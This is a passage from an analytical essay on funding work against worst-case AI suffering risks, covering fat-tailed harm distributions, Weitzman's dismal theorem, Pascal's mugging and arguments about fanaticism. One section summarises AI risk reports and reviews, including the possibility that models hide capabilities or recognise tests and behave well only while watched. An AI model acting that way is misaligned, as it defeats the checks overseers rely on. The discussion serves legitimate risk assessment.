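A lognormal distribution with a σ of 1 and a Pareto distribution with an α of 1.16 are similar over most of the range above the median. One failure in ten is more than 3.6 times as bad as the median under the lognormal, and more than 4.0 times as bad under the Pareto. But the worst 1% of failures account for 9% of expected harm under the lognormal and 53% under the Pareto.

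Suppose the world has seen thirty AI failures, none more than ten times as bad as the median. The chance of that is 73% under the lognormal and 35% under the Pareto, so the absence of a very large failure favours the lognormal by only about two to one. The two curves differ more below the median, but that doesn't help to choose between them, because analysts usually fit a Pareto only to the larger events.

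Even when the right family of curves is known, a small sample leaves the worst cases' share of expected harm uncertain. Suppose severity is lognormal and an analyst estimates a σ of 2 from 25 failures, the number of epidemics above Cirillo and Taleb's threshold. The 95% confidence interval for σ runs from about 1.6 to 2.8, so the worst 1% of failures could account for anywhere from 22% to 68% of expected harm. For a Pareto distribution, the standard error of α is roughly α divided by the square root of the number of events. Distinguishing an α of 1.16 from an α of 1, at which the mean is infinite, would therefore take about 200 large failures.

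A record can also be seriously misleading when it looks complete. In the standard example, the average harm per failure is about 1,001, but there is a 90% chance that the first hundred failures include no worst-case failure. The average harm on record would then be exactly 1.

### Outcomes and world states

The answer also depends on whether the funder ranks final outcomes or world states. Baumann calls the first distribution "ex post" and the second "ex ante", and prefers to compare world states. The world state could be the one in which civilisation eventually settles, the one when transformative AI arrives, or the one in 100 or 200 years.

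The ex post distribution is always at least as skewed as the ex ante one. By definition, the worst 1% of outcomes contain at least as much suffering as any other set of outcomes with a total probability of 1%. The futures that follow from the worst 1% of world states also have a total probability of 1%, so they can't contain more suffering, and they may contain less because some of them turn out well.

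Suppose the standard example's chance of a worst-case failure is an average over two world states. The chance is 5.5 in 10,000 in hostile worlds, which have a probability of 10%, and 0.5 in 10,000 in cooperative worlds. Worst-case failures still account for 99.9% of expected harm, but hostile worlds account for only 55% of it. Hostile worlds are on average 11 times as bad as cooperative ones, whereas a worst-case failure is a million times as bad as an ordinary one.

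With lognormal distributions, the gap can be just as large. Suppose σ is 2.2 across world states, and uncertainty about something like the size of the universe contributes an independent factor with a σ of 3. The total σ is then √(2.2² + 3²) ≈ 3.7. Including this factor, which no grant can change, raises the share of expected harm in the worst 1% of cases from about 45% to 92%.

The ex ante distribution avoids this problem, but it depends on how finely one divides the world states. Broad categories are enough for assessing a grant to improve cooperation between AI developers, but not for one to stop AI systems from carrying out threats, which requires narrower categories. A finer division can only make the distribution more skewed.

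Baumann thinks the hypothesis is more likely to be true ex post than ex ante. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks* adds that a fat tail does not necessarily mean that a few sources account for most expected suffering. Whether a high tail share would justify a narrow focus also depends on what the grants can achieve.

### Infinite means and the choice of a maximum

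The Pareto formula requires an α above 1. At 1 or below, the mean is infinite, so a share of expected harm is undefined. The exponents fitted to deaths in wars, earthquakes, storms and epidemics are mostly between 0.5 and 0.8, which is too low for the formula. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (Chen, Embrechts and Wang, 2024) collects similar results for financial losses. The estimated exponents are about 0.6 to 0.7 for nuclear accidents and cyberattacks. For banks' operational losses, six of eight business lines had exponents below 1, though only two of the six were significantly below it.

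Dividing severity into tenfold bands shows why the mean is infinite. Each band is ten times as severe as the one below it and 10^α times less probable, so it contributes 10^(1−α) times as much expected harm. If α is 1, every band contributes the same amount and the sum grows without limit. If α is 0.5, each band contributes about 3.2 times as much as the one below it.

Real harm presumably has a maximum, which makes the mean finite, but the mean then depends on that maximum. With a minimum of 1 and a maximum of H, the mean is approximately ln H when α is 1 and √H when α is 0.5. If H is 10¹², these means are about 28 and 1 million. Raising H by a factor of 100 increases them to about 32 and 10 million.

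When α is 0.5, half of the expected harm comes from failures that do at least a quarter as much harm as the maximum, H. If H is 10¹², only about one failure in a million is that bad. A funder who uses this distribution therefore relies almost entirely on a guess about the worst possible outcome.

The usual advice to spread risks can also fail when losses have an infinite mean. Chen and colleagues study independent losses with the same Pareto distribution. If α is 1 or less, holding equal parts of several losses is more likely to exceed any given level of loss than holding the whole of one. The average of n losses exceeds a high level x mainly when a single loss exceeds nx. Each of the n losses does so with probability (nx)^(−α), so the probability that at least one does is about n^(1−α) times the probability that a given loss exceeds x. With an α of 0.5, pooling 100 losses makes a very large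 average loss about ten times as likely.

Chen and colleagues show that a similar preference for holding one loss instead of diversifying persists when losses have a maximum, if that maximum is high enough. Insurers who hoped to cover AI developers by pooling their potential losses would have to account for this. The result isn't an argument against funding several kinds of safety work, because dividing a budget among grants does not pool independent losses.

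### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Economists argued at length about this problem when studying climate change. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) asked how much consumption people should give up today to guarantee one extra unit of consumption about two centuries from now. His answer depends on how poor climate change might make the people who receive it.

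Let C be future consumption after climate damage, with today's consumption set to 1. An extra unit is worth C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. With an η of 2, it is worth 10,000 times as much to people who have a hundredth of today's consumption. If Y = ln C, the value of the extra unit is e^(−ηY). Apart from a discount for time, people today should therefore give up

E[e^(−ηY)],

where E means the expected value.

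If Y has a normal distribution with a known mean μ and standard deviation s, this is a finite number, exp(−ημ + η²s²/2). But nobody knows s, which controls how far the tails spread. Weitzman supposes that people infer it from n observations, starting with a prior proportional to s^(−k), which favours no particular scale of measurement. Averaging over the possible values of s turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution. The two are almost the same in the middle, but the tails of the Student-t shrink only as a power, |y|^(−(n+k)).

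As Y falls, the value of an extra unit grows exponentially while the probability shrinks only polynomially. The growth eventually outpaces the decline, so the expected value is infinite. More observations make the tail thinner, but the expected value remains infinite for any finite number of them. The same holds for other starting distributions, because uncertainty about s is enough to produce a power-law tail.

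Weitzman then makes the answer finite by putting a floor under consumption, at the level where people die. The floor depends on a parameter λ, the amount of consumption society would give up for a lower risk of its own destruction. λ resembles the "value of a statistical life" that governments use in safety policy. With an η of 2, the floor is 1/(1 + λ), which is about 1% of today's consumption if λ is 100 and 0.1% if λ is 1,000. The dismal theorem is that the value of the extra unit grows without limit as λ does.

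In one of Weitzman's examples, society faces a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. Under his formula, it should give up about 83% of its consumption to avoid that chance if λ is 1,000, or 33% if λ is 100. Estimates of λ for individuals are around 100, but nobody knows the right value for a civilisation.

Weitzman did not think society should pay an infinite amount. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), he explains that anyone can remove the infinity by cutting off the tail or changing the utility function, but the result is then a large number that depends on obscure details of how they did it.

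### Nordhaus and other critics

The economist William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem is correct but rarely applies because its conditions are limited. His *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) offers a practical way to check whether they hold. Suppose a city plans for the worst earthquake in 100 years and bans buildings within 100 metres of a fault. It then repeats the analysis for the worst earthquake in 1,000 years, in 10,000 years and so on. If the safe distance levels off, the tail matters but a best policy exists, which Nordhaus calls weak tail dominance. If the distance keeps growing (200 metres, 400, 1,000), no best policy exists. Nordhaus calls this strong tail dominance, and it is the case the dismal theorem describes.

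Nordhaus shows that a fat tail alone does not produce strong dominance. In a simplified version of the model, the probability density of very low consumption is proportional to c^k. The value of an extra unit of consumption is then finite as long as η is less than k + 1, so the theorem requires either a very fat tail or very strong risk aversion. Nordhaus took a k of 3 from data on falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He calculated that η would then have to be at least 4 for the theorem to hold, compared with the 2 that Weitzman uses.

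This evidence is weaker than it looks because the theorem is about the chance of a global collapse, and the data contain none. They cover national disasters, such as civil wars and collapses in commodity prices, during a period when the rest of the world could still trade and send aid.

Nordhaus's better objection is that the theorem leaves out policy. Even if the expected damage from asteroids were infinite, the worst asteroids wouldn't affect which policy to choose if nothing could stop them. *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (Millner, 2013) discusses a related objection, that an infinite value for one extra unit of future consumption only shows that people should send more than a tiny amount into the future. Once they have sent enough to rule out destitution, the next unit has an ordinary finite value.

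Millner replies that this assumes people can send consumption to the future with certainty, whereas cutting emissions only makes extreme warming less likely. In Millner's model, the infinity can persist at every level of spending if the remaining tail is fat enough. If damage grows as the square of temperature and the temperature density falls as the inverse square, this happens when η is above 1.5.

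Critics have also questioned whether the tail is so heavy. The power law follows from the prior on s, and Millner points out that the principle of maximum entropy, another standard way of representing ignorance, gives a prior with a thinner tail. Physics may also limit how much the planet can warm by any given date, but Millner doesn't find this reassuring, since consumption could fall to zero at a temperature below that limit.

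He does accept the criticism of the utility function. If extra consumption has only a limited value even to the very poorest, the infinity disappears, and society has to decide how bad the worst catastrophe would be. That decision is difficult because, as Millner shows, a few extremely risk-averse people can dominate the total, so society's utility can lack a floor even if every individual's has one.

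In *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, Anthoff and Tol (2022) tested the theorem using estimates of the social cost of carbon, the damage from emitting one more tonne. They estimated the tail index for three widely used climate-economy models. The results from two models did not support the theorem, while those from the third supported it at low discount rates. A meta-analysis of published estimates gave what Anthoff and Tol call "qualified support". So researchers disagree about whether the tail is fat enough to matter, even in a field with decades of data and models.

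### What carries over to AI harm

The assumption that nobody knows the scale of the tail applies to AI at least as well as to climate change. Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen possible catastrophes that might deserve the same analysis. He thought climate change was more worrying than asteroids or genetically modified crops because people know less about its tail. They have data on asteroids' orbits and past impacts, and they know that evolution has tried countless combinations of genes. They have neither kind of evidence for AI, so by Weitzman's test it belongs with climate change.

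Weitzman's result can apply to AI harm without his assumption about risk aversion. In his climate model, an exponential appears because very poor people value consumption highly. If the severity of an AI failure is lognormal, severity is itself the exponential of a normal variable. A funder who counts harm in direct proportion to its size therefore also gets an infinite mean if they have to estimate that variable's standard deviation, σ, from data with a prior like Weitzman's.

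A version with two possible values of σ shows how this happens. Suppose the median failure has a severity of 1, and the funder is 90% confident that σ is 2 and 10% confident that it is 4. The mean of a lognormal distribution with a median of 1 is exp(σ²/2), which is 7.4 when σ is 2 and about 3,000 when σ is 4. The overall mean is about 305, and 98% of it comes from the 10% chance that σ is 4. Adding a 1% chance that σ is 5 would raise the mean to nearly 3,000.

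Weitzman's floor applies less well to s-risks than to human extinction. The loss from extinction has something like a natural limit, since people can't lose more than everything they have and all the value their future would have had. An s-risk can be worse than that. Physical resources still limit how bad it could be, but Sotala and Gloor's estimates of how many minds could exist suggest that this limit is extremely high. A funder who includes s-risks therefore has even less idea where to cut off the tail.

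Nordhaus's point about policy fully applies here, and it makes the funder's problem easier. Suppose the severity of failures in the standard example follows a Pareto distribution with an α of 0.5. Worst-case work still removes 5% of the harm from the worst failure in a thousand, and ordinary softening removes 2% from the rest. If the maximum severity rises from 10⁸ to 10¹², worst-case work goes from about 25 times as good as ordinary softening to about 2,500 times. Compared with prevention, it only goes from 4.5 times as good to 5 times, because prevention also gets nearly all its value from the tail. On these assumptions, the funder can rank the three grants without knowing the maximum, because their order doesn't change. But the harm that worst-case work averts grows more than a hundredfold, so the funder can't say how much money the work deserves compared with causes outside AI.

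## Testing whether a small probability can be relied on

The comparisons so far have used an assumed probability of 1 in 10,000 for a worst-case failure, but nobody can measure this probability. A funder has to decide whether the estimate is reliable enough to multiply by a million, or whether it is "Pascalian", meaning that acting on it would be like handing the mugger a wallet.

### Which probability is small

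People who argue about tiny probabilities often mean different probabilities. In the standard example, a worst-case failure has a probability of 1 in 10,000, but the chance that worst-case work prevents one is 5 in a million. If there is a 50% chance that someone else would have paid for the same work, the chance that funding it prevents a failure falls to 2.5 in a million.

The severity figure can be an average that includes another small probability. Worst-case failures might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a billion units of harm and otherwise cause very little. The average would still be a million, but the grant's chance of averting the billion units would be only 5 in a billion. This problem often comes up in debates about AI safety. When critics compare the argument to Pascal's, people in the field reply that they put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, which is not tiny.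 But the critics may mean the chance that the future would otherwise contain an astronomical number of minds, and a high risk of extinction makes that chance smaller.

Tarsney separates small probabilities from small differences in probability, using two choices between a safe bet and a long shot. Here they are with the small quantity set to one in a million and the payoffs given as amounts of good.

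| Choice | State | Probability | Safe bet | Long shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small probability | A | 0.999998 | 1 | 0 |
| Small probability | B | 0.000002 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Small difference | A | 0.499999 | 1,000,001 | 0 |
| Small difference | B | 0.500001 | 1 | 1,000,000 |

In the first choice, the long shot almost certainly yields nothing, while in the second, both options offer roughly an even chance of a million and no outcome is improbable. In both choices, though, taking the long shot means giving up a sure gain of 1 to raise the chance of a million by 2 in a million, which makes its expected value exactly 1 higher than the safe bet's. Tarsney thinks that anyone who finds the first long shot unreasonable will feel the same about the second. Voting resembles the second choice, since a voter's candidate usually has a fair chance anyway and one vote raises it very slightly.

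The two quantities also need different evidence. A survey or a historical record can support a baseline probability, but it provides little evidence of how much a grant would change that probability. Experts could agree that the chance of an s-risk is 1% and still have no idea whether a particular research project would lower it by a millionth, leave it unchanged or raise it.

Writing on the "epistemic challenge", the worry that long-term effects are too hard to predict, Tarsney estimates that a fairly large investment has about a 2 in 10¹⁴ chance of making any difference to the far future. Most of the expected value could then depend on further assumptions, such as the settlement of other stars, which might lower the relevant probability to around 1 in 10¹⁸. With more optimistic inputs, including a 1 in 10 million chance of making a difference, he gets 1 in 10⁸ or more. He warns against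 taking these numbers too literally, and they concern work on the far future in general, not grants to prevent s-risks. But a funder can't settle the matter by looking up an estimate when assumptions that a reasonable person could hold give answers ten billion times apart.

### How small is too small

A one-in-a-million chance can be large enough to act on. People act on such chances all the time, and hardly anyone thinks they have fallen for a Pascal's mugging. Airlines make pilots practise for engine failures that most of them will never see. Jet engines fail about once in 400,000 hours of flight, and fewer than one flight in a million ends in a fatal crash because of an engine failure. Engineers inspect buildings whose chance of collapsing in a given year is about one in a million or lower. Astronomers search for asteroids as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs, though one that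 size hits Earth only about every 150 million years, a chance of about 1 in 1.5 million per century. People vote in elections with ten million voters, where one person's chance of casting the deciding vote is at most about one in a million.

By this standard, a probability of 5 in a million passes. But the comparison makes worst-case work look better than it should, because most of these small risks recur. A pedestrian who crosses a road without looking has very roughly an 8 in a million chance of being injured, but someone who did this once a day for 70 years would have nearly a one in five chance. Airlines operate millions of flights a year, so over time their precautions save a countable number of lives. Worst-case work doesn't repeat like this. Even if funders paid for every useful project, the work would matter only in the one future in 10,000 that would otherwise contain a worst-case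 failure.

The pedestrian example also shows a problem with any fixed cutoff. If a thousand donors each paid a thousandth of the worst-case grant, each would have a 5 in a billion chance of making the difference. A donor who ignored chances below one in a million would refuse, while a single funder with the same cutoff would pay for the whole grant.

Where a small probability comes from is a better guide to whether it can be relied on than how small it is. As an electorate grows, the chance of casting the deciding vote shrinks roughly in proportion, but the number of people who benefit from a better government grows in proportion too. The case for voting is therefore about as good with a billion voters as with a million. Likewise, suppose astronomers calculated from known orbits that a new telescope had a one in a trillion chance of averting extinction. A funder could reasonably use that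 figure because the astronomers could explain how they got it and how wrong it might be, whereas a made-up figure could be a million times too high.

How accurate the probability needs to be depends on the decision. With the other numbers in the standard example fixed, worst-case work ranks first as long as the probability of a worst-case failure is above about 1 in 25 million. The estimate of 1 in 10,000 could therefore be almost 2,500 times too high without changing the funder's choice. That margin is generous if the estimate is based on data, but it may not be if the estimate is based on intuition.

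### Many pathways to an s-risk

The case that s-risks are probable enough to take seriously rests mostly on general considerations. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* begins with the many ways an s-risk could arise. Even if digital minds were impossible, for example, the risks from industrial exploitation of animals and from authoritarian control would remain. Deliberate cruelty, indifference and nature have also all caused suffering on a huge scale before. Technology keeps adding new ways to cause suffering, and the future population could be enormous. The Center concedes that nobody can calculate the probability precisely, but considers it unreasonable to treat it as negligible.

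If n independent pathways each have a probability p, the chance that at least one occurs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If ten pathways are independent and each has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the chance that at least one occurs is about 1%. But the pathways are probably correlated, because nearly all of them require civilisation, or the AI systems that replace it, to expand far beyond its present size. Suppose all ten depend on one condition with a probability of 0.2%, and each has an independent 50% chance if the condition holds. Each pathway still has a probability of 1 in 1,000, but the chance that at least one occurs is only about 0.2%.

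Correlation between pathways can't bring the total below the probability of the most likely one, but bad guesses can cause a much larger error. If ten pathways were each given 1 in 1,000 and should have been given 1 in a million, the total is 1 in 100,000 instead of 1%. The errors are unlikely to cancel out if the same people made all the guesses in the same way. There is also no natural limit to how many pathways someone can list. Someone who gives at least 1 in 1,000 to every scenario they can't rule out will get 1% from ten scenarios and nearly 10% from a hundred, and can turn ten into a hundred by describing them in more detail.

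The point about familiar mechanisms is stronger because it relies on things that have happened. Factory farming shows that a society can cause immense suffering that hardly anyone wants. This makes it plausible that a much larger civilisation would do something similar, though a funder can't work out from it how likely that is. More technology and more people would increase the harm if it happened, but technology could also remove the reasons for it, as cheap meat substitutes might.

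Having many pathways also makes a narrow grant less effective. The Center for Reducing Suffering notes that avoiding an s-risk means avoiding it along every pathway. If the standard example's probability of 1 in 10,000 were spread evenly over ten pathways, a grant that addressed only one would have to prevent half of the failures on that pathway to achieve the assumed 5%. So a funder who uses the number of pathways to justify a higher probability should also lower the estimate of what a narrow grant can do. Work that affects many pathways, such as reducing conflict between AI systems, might not have this problem.

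### Sceptical priors and selection

Even a carefully made estimate needs correction if it is unusually high. The standard method starts from a prior, here a distribution of how much good grants of this kind do, which the funder settles on before looking at the estimate for any particular grant. Bayes' theorem then combines the two. If both the prior and the error in the estimate are normally distributed, the result is

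adjusted value = m + (x − m) × τ² / (τ² + s²),

where m and τ are the mean and standard deviation of the prior, x is the estimate and s is its standard error.

Suppose that grants of this size avert 1 unit of harm on average, with a standard deviation of 1. An analyst estimates that worst-case work averts 5 units, with a standard error of 5. The adjusted value is 1 + 4/26, or about 1.15, which removes most of its advantage over prevention. If the analyst had claimed 500 units with a standard error of 500, the adjusted value would be 1.002. The larger claim changes the funder's estimate less because its standard error is also larger.

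This correction discounts extravagant claims so heavily mainly because it uses a normal prior, which treats a grant worth 500 units as 499 standard deviations above the average, and so effectively impossible. A funder who thinks a few grants might be vastly better than the rest should use a heavy-tailed prior. The next table gives the expected value after correction, in multiples of a typical grant, when the analyst's estimate is usually off by a factor of about 10.

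| Prior for the value of grants | Estimate of 1 million | Estimate of 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, with a typical spread of a factor of 10 | 3,800 | 120,000 |
| Pareto, α = 1 | 71,000 | 71 million |
| Pareto, α = 0.5 | 1 million | 1 billion |

The lognormal prior pulls the logarithm of the estimate halfway back towards that of a typical grant, so it shrinks larger claims by larger factors. The Pareto prior divides every very large estimate by the same factor,

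exp((α − ½)s²),

where s is now the standard deviation of the error in the estimate's natural logarithm. This factor is about 14 when α is 1. When α is 0.5 it is 1, so the expected value does not shrink at all.

Tarsney mentions that published cost-effectiveness estimates for health and social programmes have heavy tails, either lognormal or power-law, which is some evidence against the normal prior. But errors spread the estimates out, so the programmes probably differ less than the estimates do. Nobody has a comparable record for worst-case work, whose estimates are likely to be off by much more than a factor of 10. Shrinkage is a good reason to distrust a high estimate, but how much to distrust it depends on a prior that the funder has to choose with little evidence.

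Selection makes high estimates even less trustworthy. If a funder compares twenty equally good grants, and each estimate is typically off by a factor of 10 in either direction, the highest estimate will typically be about 70 times the grant's true value. If some of the estimates are more speculative than others, the highest will usually be one of the speculative ones. A correct prior would correct for this, but a funder who picks the highest number will be disappointed on average. Scenarios are also selected, because people who search for the worst possible futures describe the most extreme ones they find, and a detailed description can make a scenario seem more likely than it is.

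An error in the estimated probability of a worst-case failure hardly affects the choice between worst-case work and prevention, because both get nearly all their value from averting such failures. The choice depends more on whether worst-case work prevents 5% of them and prevention 1%, and little evidence supports either figure.

### Replies to the mugger

Pascal's mugger makes a claim that no amount of ordinary shrinkage seems able to handle, because he can always promise more. One reply is that the probability of a claim should fall as its stakes rise. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, test this reply in a dialogue that continues Bostrom's story. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can deliver x days of bliss at

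1 / (10⁶ × (x + 1,000)).

Multiplied by x, this is always less than a millionth of a day. No specific promise is worth the wallet, however large x is.

The mugger then introduces his Boss. If he was going to promise x days, the Boss will have 2ˣ others silently promise the same. Pascal had put the chance of a promise of x days at 1/2ˣ, so the two factors cancel, and the expected value becomes

Σ x / (10⁶ × (x + 1,000)), summed over x = 1, 2, 3, …

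The terms approach a millionth rather than zero, so the sum grows without limit. Pascal finds the story about the others absurd and divides the total by 1,000 quadrillion, but the result is still infinite. He could make the sum finite again by choosing a probability that falls exponentially with x. The mugger objects that Pascal's only reason for doing this is that he wants to keep his wallet, and that the new formula might fail on the next story too.

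This reply does not transfer easily from muggers to AI. A mugger can double his promise just by saying so, which means the size of the promise is no evidence that he can keep it. How quickly physical harms become less likely as they get larger is an empirical question. With the tail exponents of 0.5 to 0.8 found for wars and disasters, a death toll ten times as high is only about three to six times as rare, so the drop in probability does not cancel the higher stakes. These records end far below astronomical harm. Probability may well fall faster at that scale, but a funder would need an argument about AI to show that it does.

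Hiller and Hasan prefer a different solution, modelled on the old objection that Pascal's wager ignores all the other gods who might exist. A stranger in the dialogue points out that another visitor might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss precisely because he refused the mugger. This seems no less likely than the mugger keeping his word. The mugger drew attention only to the remote possibilities that favour handing over the wallet. Once Pascal also counts those that favour refusing, the two cancel, and he can keep his wallet without giving up expected value or ignoring small probabilities in general.

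But the expected values on the two sides have to match very closely. Bostrom's mugger makes an offer worth 100 happy days in expectation. If the other visitor were even 1% less likely to appear, the difference would be worth one happy day, which is as much as the wallet is worth. If the mugger promised more, a smaller mismatch would be enough to equal the wallet's value. Yudkowsky did not think this kind of reply solves the problem. Hiller and Hasan answer that Pascal has no reason to expect more from one set of remote possibilities than from the other. They accept that if he did, perhaps he should pay.

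They also argue that the mugger's behaviour is evidence against him, because a being with unlimited powers would hardly need Pascal's wallet. If such a being were a hundredth as likely as an ordinary person to try this, Bayes' theorem would reduce a prior of 1 in 10 quadrillion to about 1 in a quintillion. On this view, the offer should make Pascal less confident that the mugger has such powers, whereas Bostrom and Yudkowsky treat the mugger's testimony as evidence that he does.

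Symmetry fails when someone has a reason to think one effect is more likely than its opposite. Hiller and Hasan's Pascal still counts the small harm from driving his car, because emissions are more likely to make the world worse than better. Worst-case work needs the same kind of reason. Research that makes an AI system less likely to carry out threats has one, at least on paper, but a vague hope of improving the far future may not. A grant could also backfire. If it had a 5 in a million chance of preventing a worst-case failure and a 4 in a million chance of causing one, it would avert about 1 unit of expected harm, no better than prevention. If both chances were 5 in a million, it would avert no expected harm.

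### Why low AI risk is hard to establish

Showing that the risk is low is difficult even for existing AI systems. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) assessed the Claude models that Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025. It concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned models, meaning ones with goals their developers did not intend, contributing substantially to a catastrophe.

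Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that newer models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that shows up everywhere but that nobody has noticed. Anthropic supports this with four lines of evidence. Experience with earlier models and tests of the current ones each make such misalignment "unlikely", while experiments with deliberately bad training and a review of the actual training each make it "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong. For example, the models might have hidden capabilities, or might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

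Several moderately good checks can make a very low probability seem well supported. If four independent checks would each miss a dangerous model one time in ten, all four would miss it one time in 10,000. But if there is a 2% chance that the model recognises the tests and behaves well in all of them, they will all miss it at least 2% of the time. A shared weakness matters much more here than it did for the pathways to an s-risk, because the low figure depends on the checks failing independently.

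*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, examines Anthropic's argument. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but did not remove anything.

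A risk that is low because models can't do much will not stay low as they improve. Anthropic shared far more non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July 2026 models was low. The review also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated AI research. Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to bound the risk confidently even for the coming months.

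These reviews concern catastrophes in general and say nothing directly about s-risks. They do bear on how much confidence a funder can place in any very low figure. Suppose an argument puts the probability of a worst-case failure at 1 in 10,000, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is badly flawed, in which case the probability is 5%. The overall probability is then

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0006,

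six times the original figure, and most of it comes from the chance of a flaw.

Doubts about the evidence can also lower an estimate. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many studies which describe AI misbehaviour in human terms need stronger evidence before anyone bases critical safety decisions on them. A funder might estimate a probability at 1 in 10,000, but halve it if such studies turned out to be wrong. A 50% chance that they are wrong would then lower the estimate to 0.75 in 10,000.

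## The arguments for and against letting tiny probabilities decide

After checking the probabilities, a funder may still conclude that a grant has a tiny chance of preventing an enormous harm. Fanaticism is the view that there is no limit to how much weight such a chance can have, and anti-fanaticism is the view that there must be one. Philosophers have found serious arguments against both. They mostly discuss tiny chances of something wonderful, but nearly all of their arguments also apply to harms, the concern of worst-case work. Tarsney expects many people to find fanaticism easier to accept about harms than about goods.

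### Many small trades

Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with a probability of 0.998, and so on. Every exchange looks like a bargain, but after 50,000 of them the person almost certainly dies at once. The same chain works for misery:

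| Trades | Years of misery | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.997 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | about 2 in 10²² |

Each row seems worse than the one before, because ten times as much misery easily outweighs a 0.1% cut in its probability. If "worse than" is transitive, meaning that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C, the last row is worse than the first. One should then choose a guaranteed year of misery over a 2 in 10²² chance of misery lasting much longer.

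The argument works with figures other than ten and 0.1%, as long as there is some fixed percentage by which one can always cut the probability and still make the prospect worse by increasing the harm enough. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory must have one of three unattractive features: it is reckless (their word for fanatical), it is timid, or it gives up transitivity. Under a timid theory, at some point no increase in the harm makes up for a slight cut in its probability.

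They also have an argument against timidity that doesn't involve large reductions in harm. Suppose there is a 10% chance that 1,000 people will suffer. Now suppose instead that, if this event happens, 10,000 people suffer in 99% of cases and 999 in the other 1%. This is surely worse. Each further change multiplies the number of victims in the 99% by ten and reduces the number in the 1% by one. After 1,000 changes in total, there is a 9.9% chance that 10¹⁰⁰³ people suffer, and otherwise nobody does. Anyone who agrees that every change made things worse must also agree that this final outcome is worse than the original 10% chance of 1,000 victims.

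However, the chain gives a funder little guidance on the standard example. By the time the probability has fallen to 1 in 10,000, the misery lasts about 10⁹²⁰⁰ years, so someone could accept every trade and still doubt that a harm of 1,000,000 deserves much attention at that probability.

Wilkinson, who defends fanaticism, admits that some people would rather reject one of the trades than accept the conclusion, so he adds a dilemma. Suppose that, on some view, no harm with a one-in-a-million probability is worse than 100 certain deaths, but a one-in-a-million chance of 10 billion deaths is worse than one certain death. If both death tolls are multiplied by 100, the unlikely harm is no longer worse, although the two choices have the same structure.

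The alternative is that no harm with a one-in-a-million probability, however great, is worse than a pinprick that is certain. Then there must be two almost identical probabilities, between one in a million and certainty, such that no catastrophe at the lower one is worse than a pinprick at the higher one. Wilkinson finds both results absurd. The change of ranking is much easier to accept, because utility need not be proportional to value.

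### Suffering that nobody can affect

People deciding whether to prevent some suffering today should not need to know how much the ancient Egyptians suffered, since they can't change it. Under the more general principle of separability, if A is worse than B, then A is still worse when the same distant suffering is added to both, even if nobody knows how much of it there is.

Beckstead and Thomas use this idea to support the trades in the chain. In one example, A has a 0.999 probability of making a million people suffer and B has a 0.001 probability of making ten people suffer, so A is obviously worse. Whether ten ancient Egyptians suffered happens to depend on the same unknown fact.

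| People who suffer | Probability 0.999 | Probability 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| Ancient Egypt | 10 | 0 |
| A and Egypt | 1,000,010 | 0 |
| B and Egypt | 10 | 10 |

By separability, a 0.999 chance of 1,000,010 victims is worse than ten victims for certain, which is like a trade in the chain. The same construction with smaller probabilities supports the later trades, so separability and transitivity together lead to fanaticism. Anyone who refuses one of the trades has to let the Egyptians' suffering affect the comparison between A and B.

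Wilkinson relies on a weaker principle, Background Independence, which applies only when the amount of distant suffering is known. His example is the ancient Indus Valley, about which archaeologists know less than they do about Egypt. If someone accepts this principle but rejects fanaticism, there will be a long shot and a safe option for which their judgment depends on not knowing what happened in the Indus Valley. They must judge the long shot better while they don't know, even though they would not judge it better after learning the facts, whatever those turned out to be. Wilkinson considers it more absurd to reject a conclusion they know they would reach after years of archaeology than to accept fanaticism.

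Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, objects that the general principles behind both arguments contradict a much safer one, that we should prefer a prospect that stochastically dominates another. One prospect stochastically dominates another if, for every level of value, it is at least as likely to turn out at least that well, and for some level it is more likely. Hardly anyone denies this principle, but it is inconsistent with separability if only the number of victims matters. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved the underlying result, and Goodsell applied it to population ethics.

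The proof uses lotteries with infinitely many possible outcomes. In lottery W, someone flips a coin until it lands heads, and 2, 4, 8 or more people suffer, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Lotteries X and Y have the same probabilities but one victim fewer each time (1, 3, 7 and so on), so W is worse than either. By separability, W here and the same W in a distant galaxy must be worse than X here and Y there. Now let an extra coin determine how X and Y line up with W:

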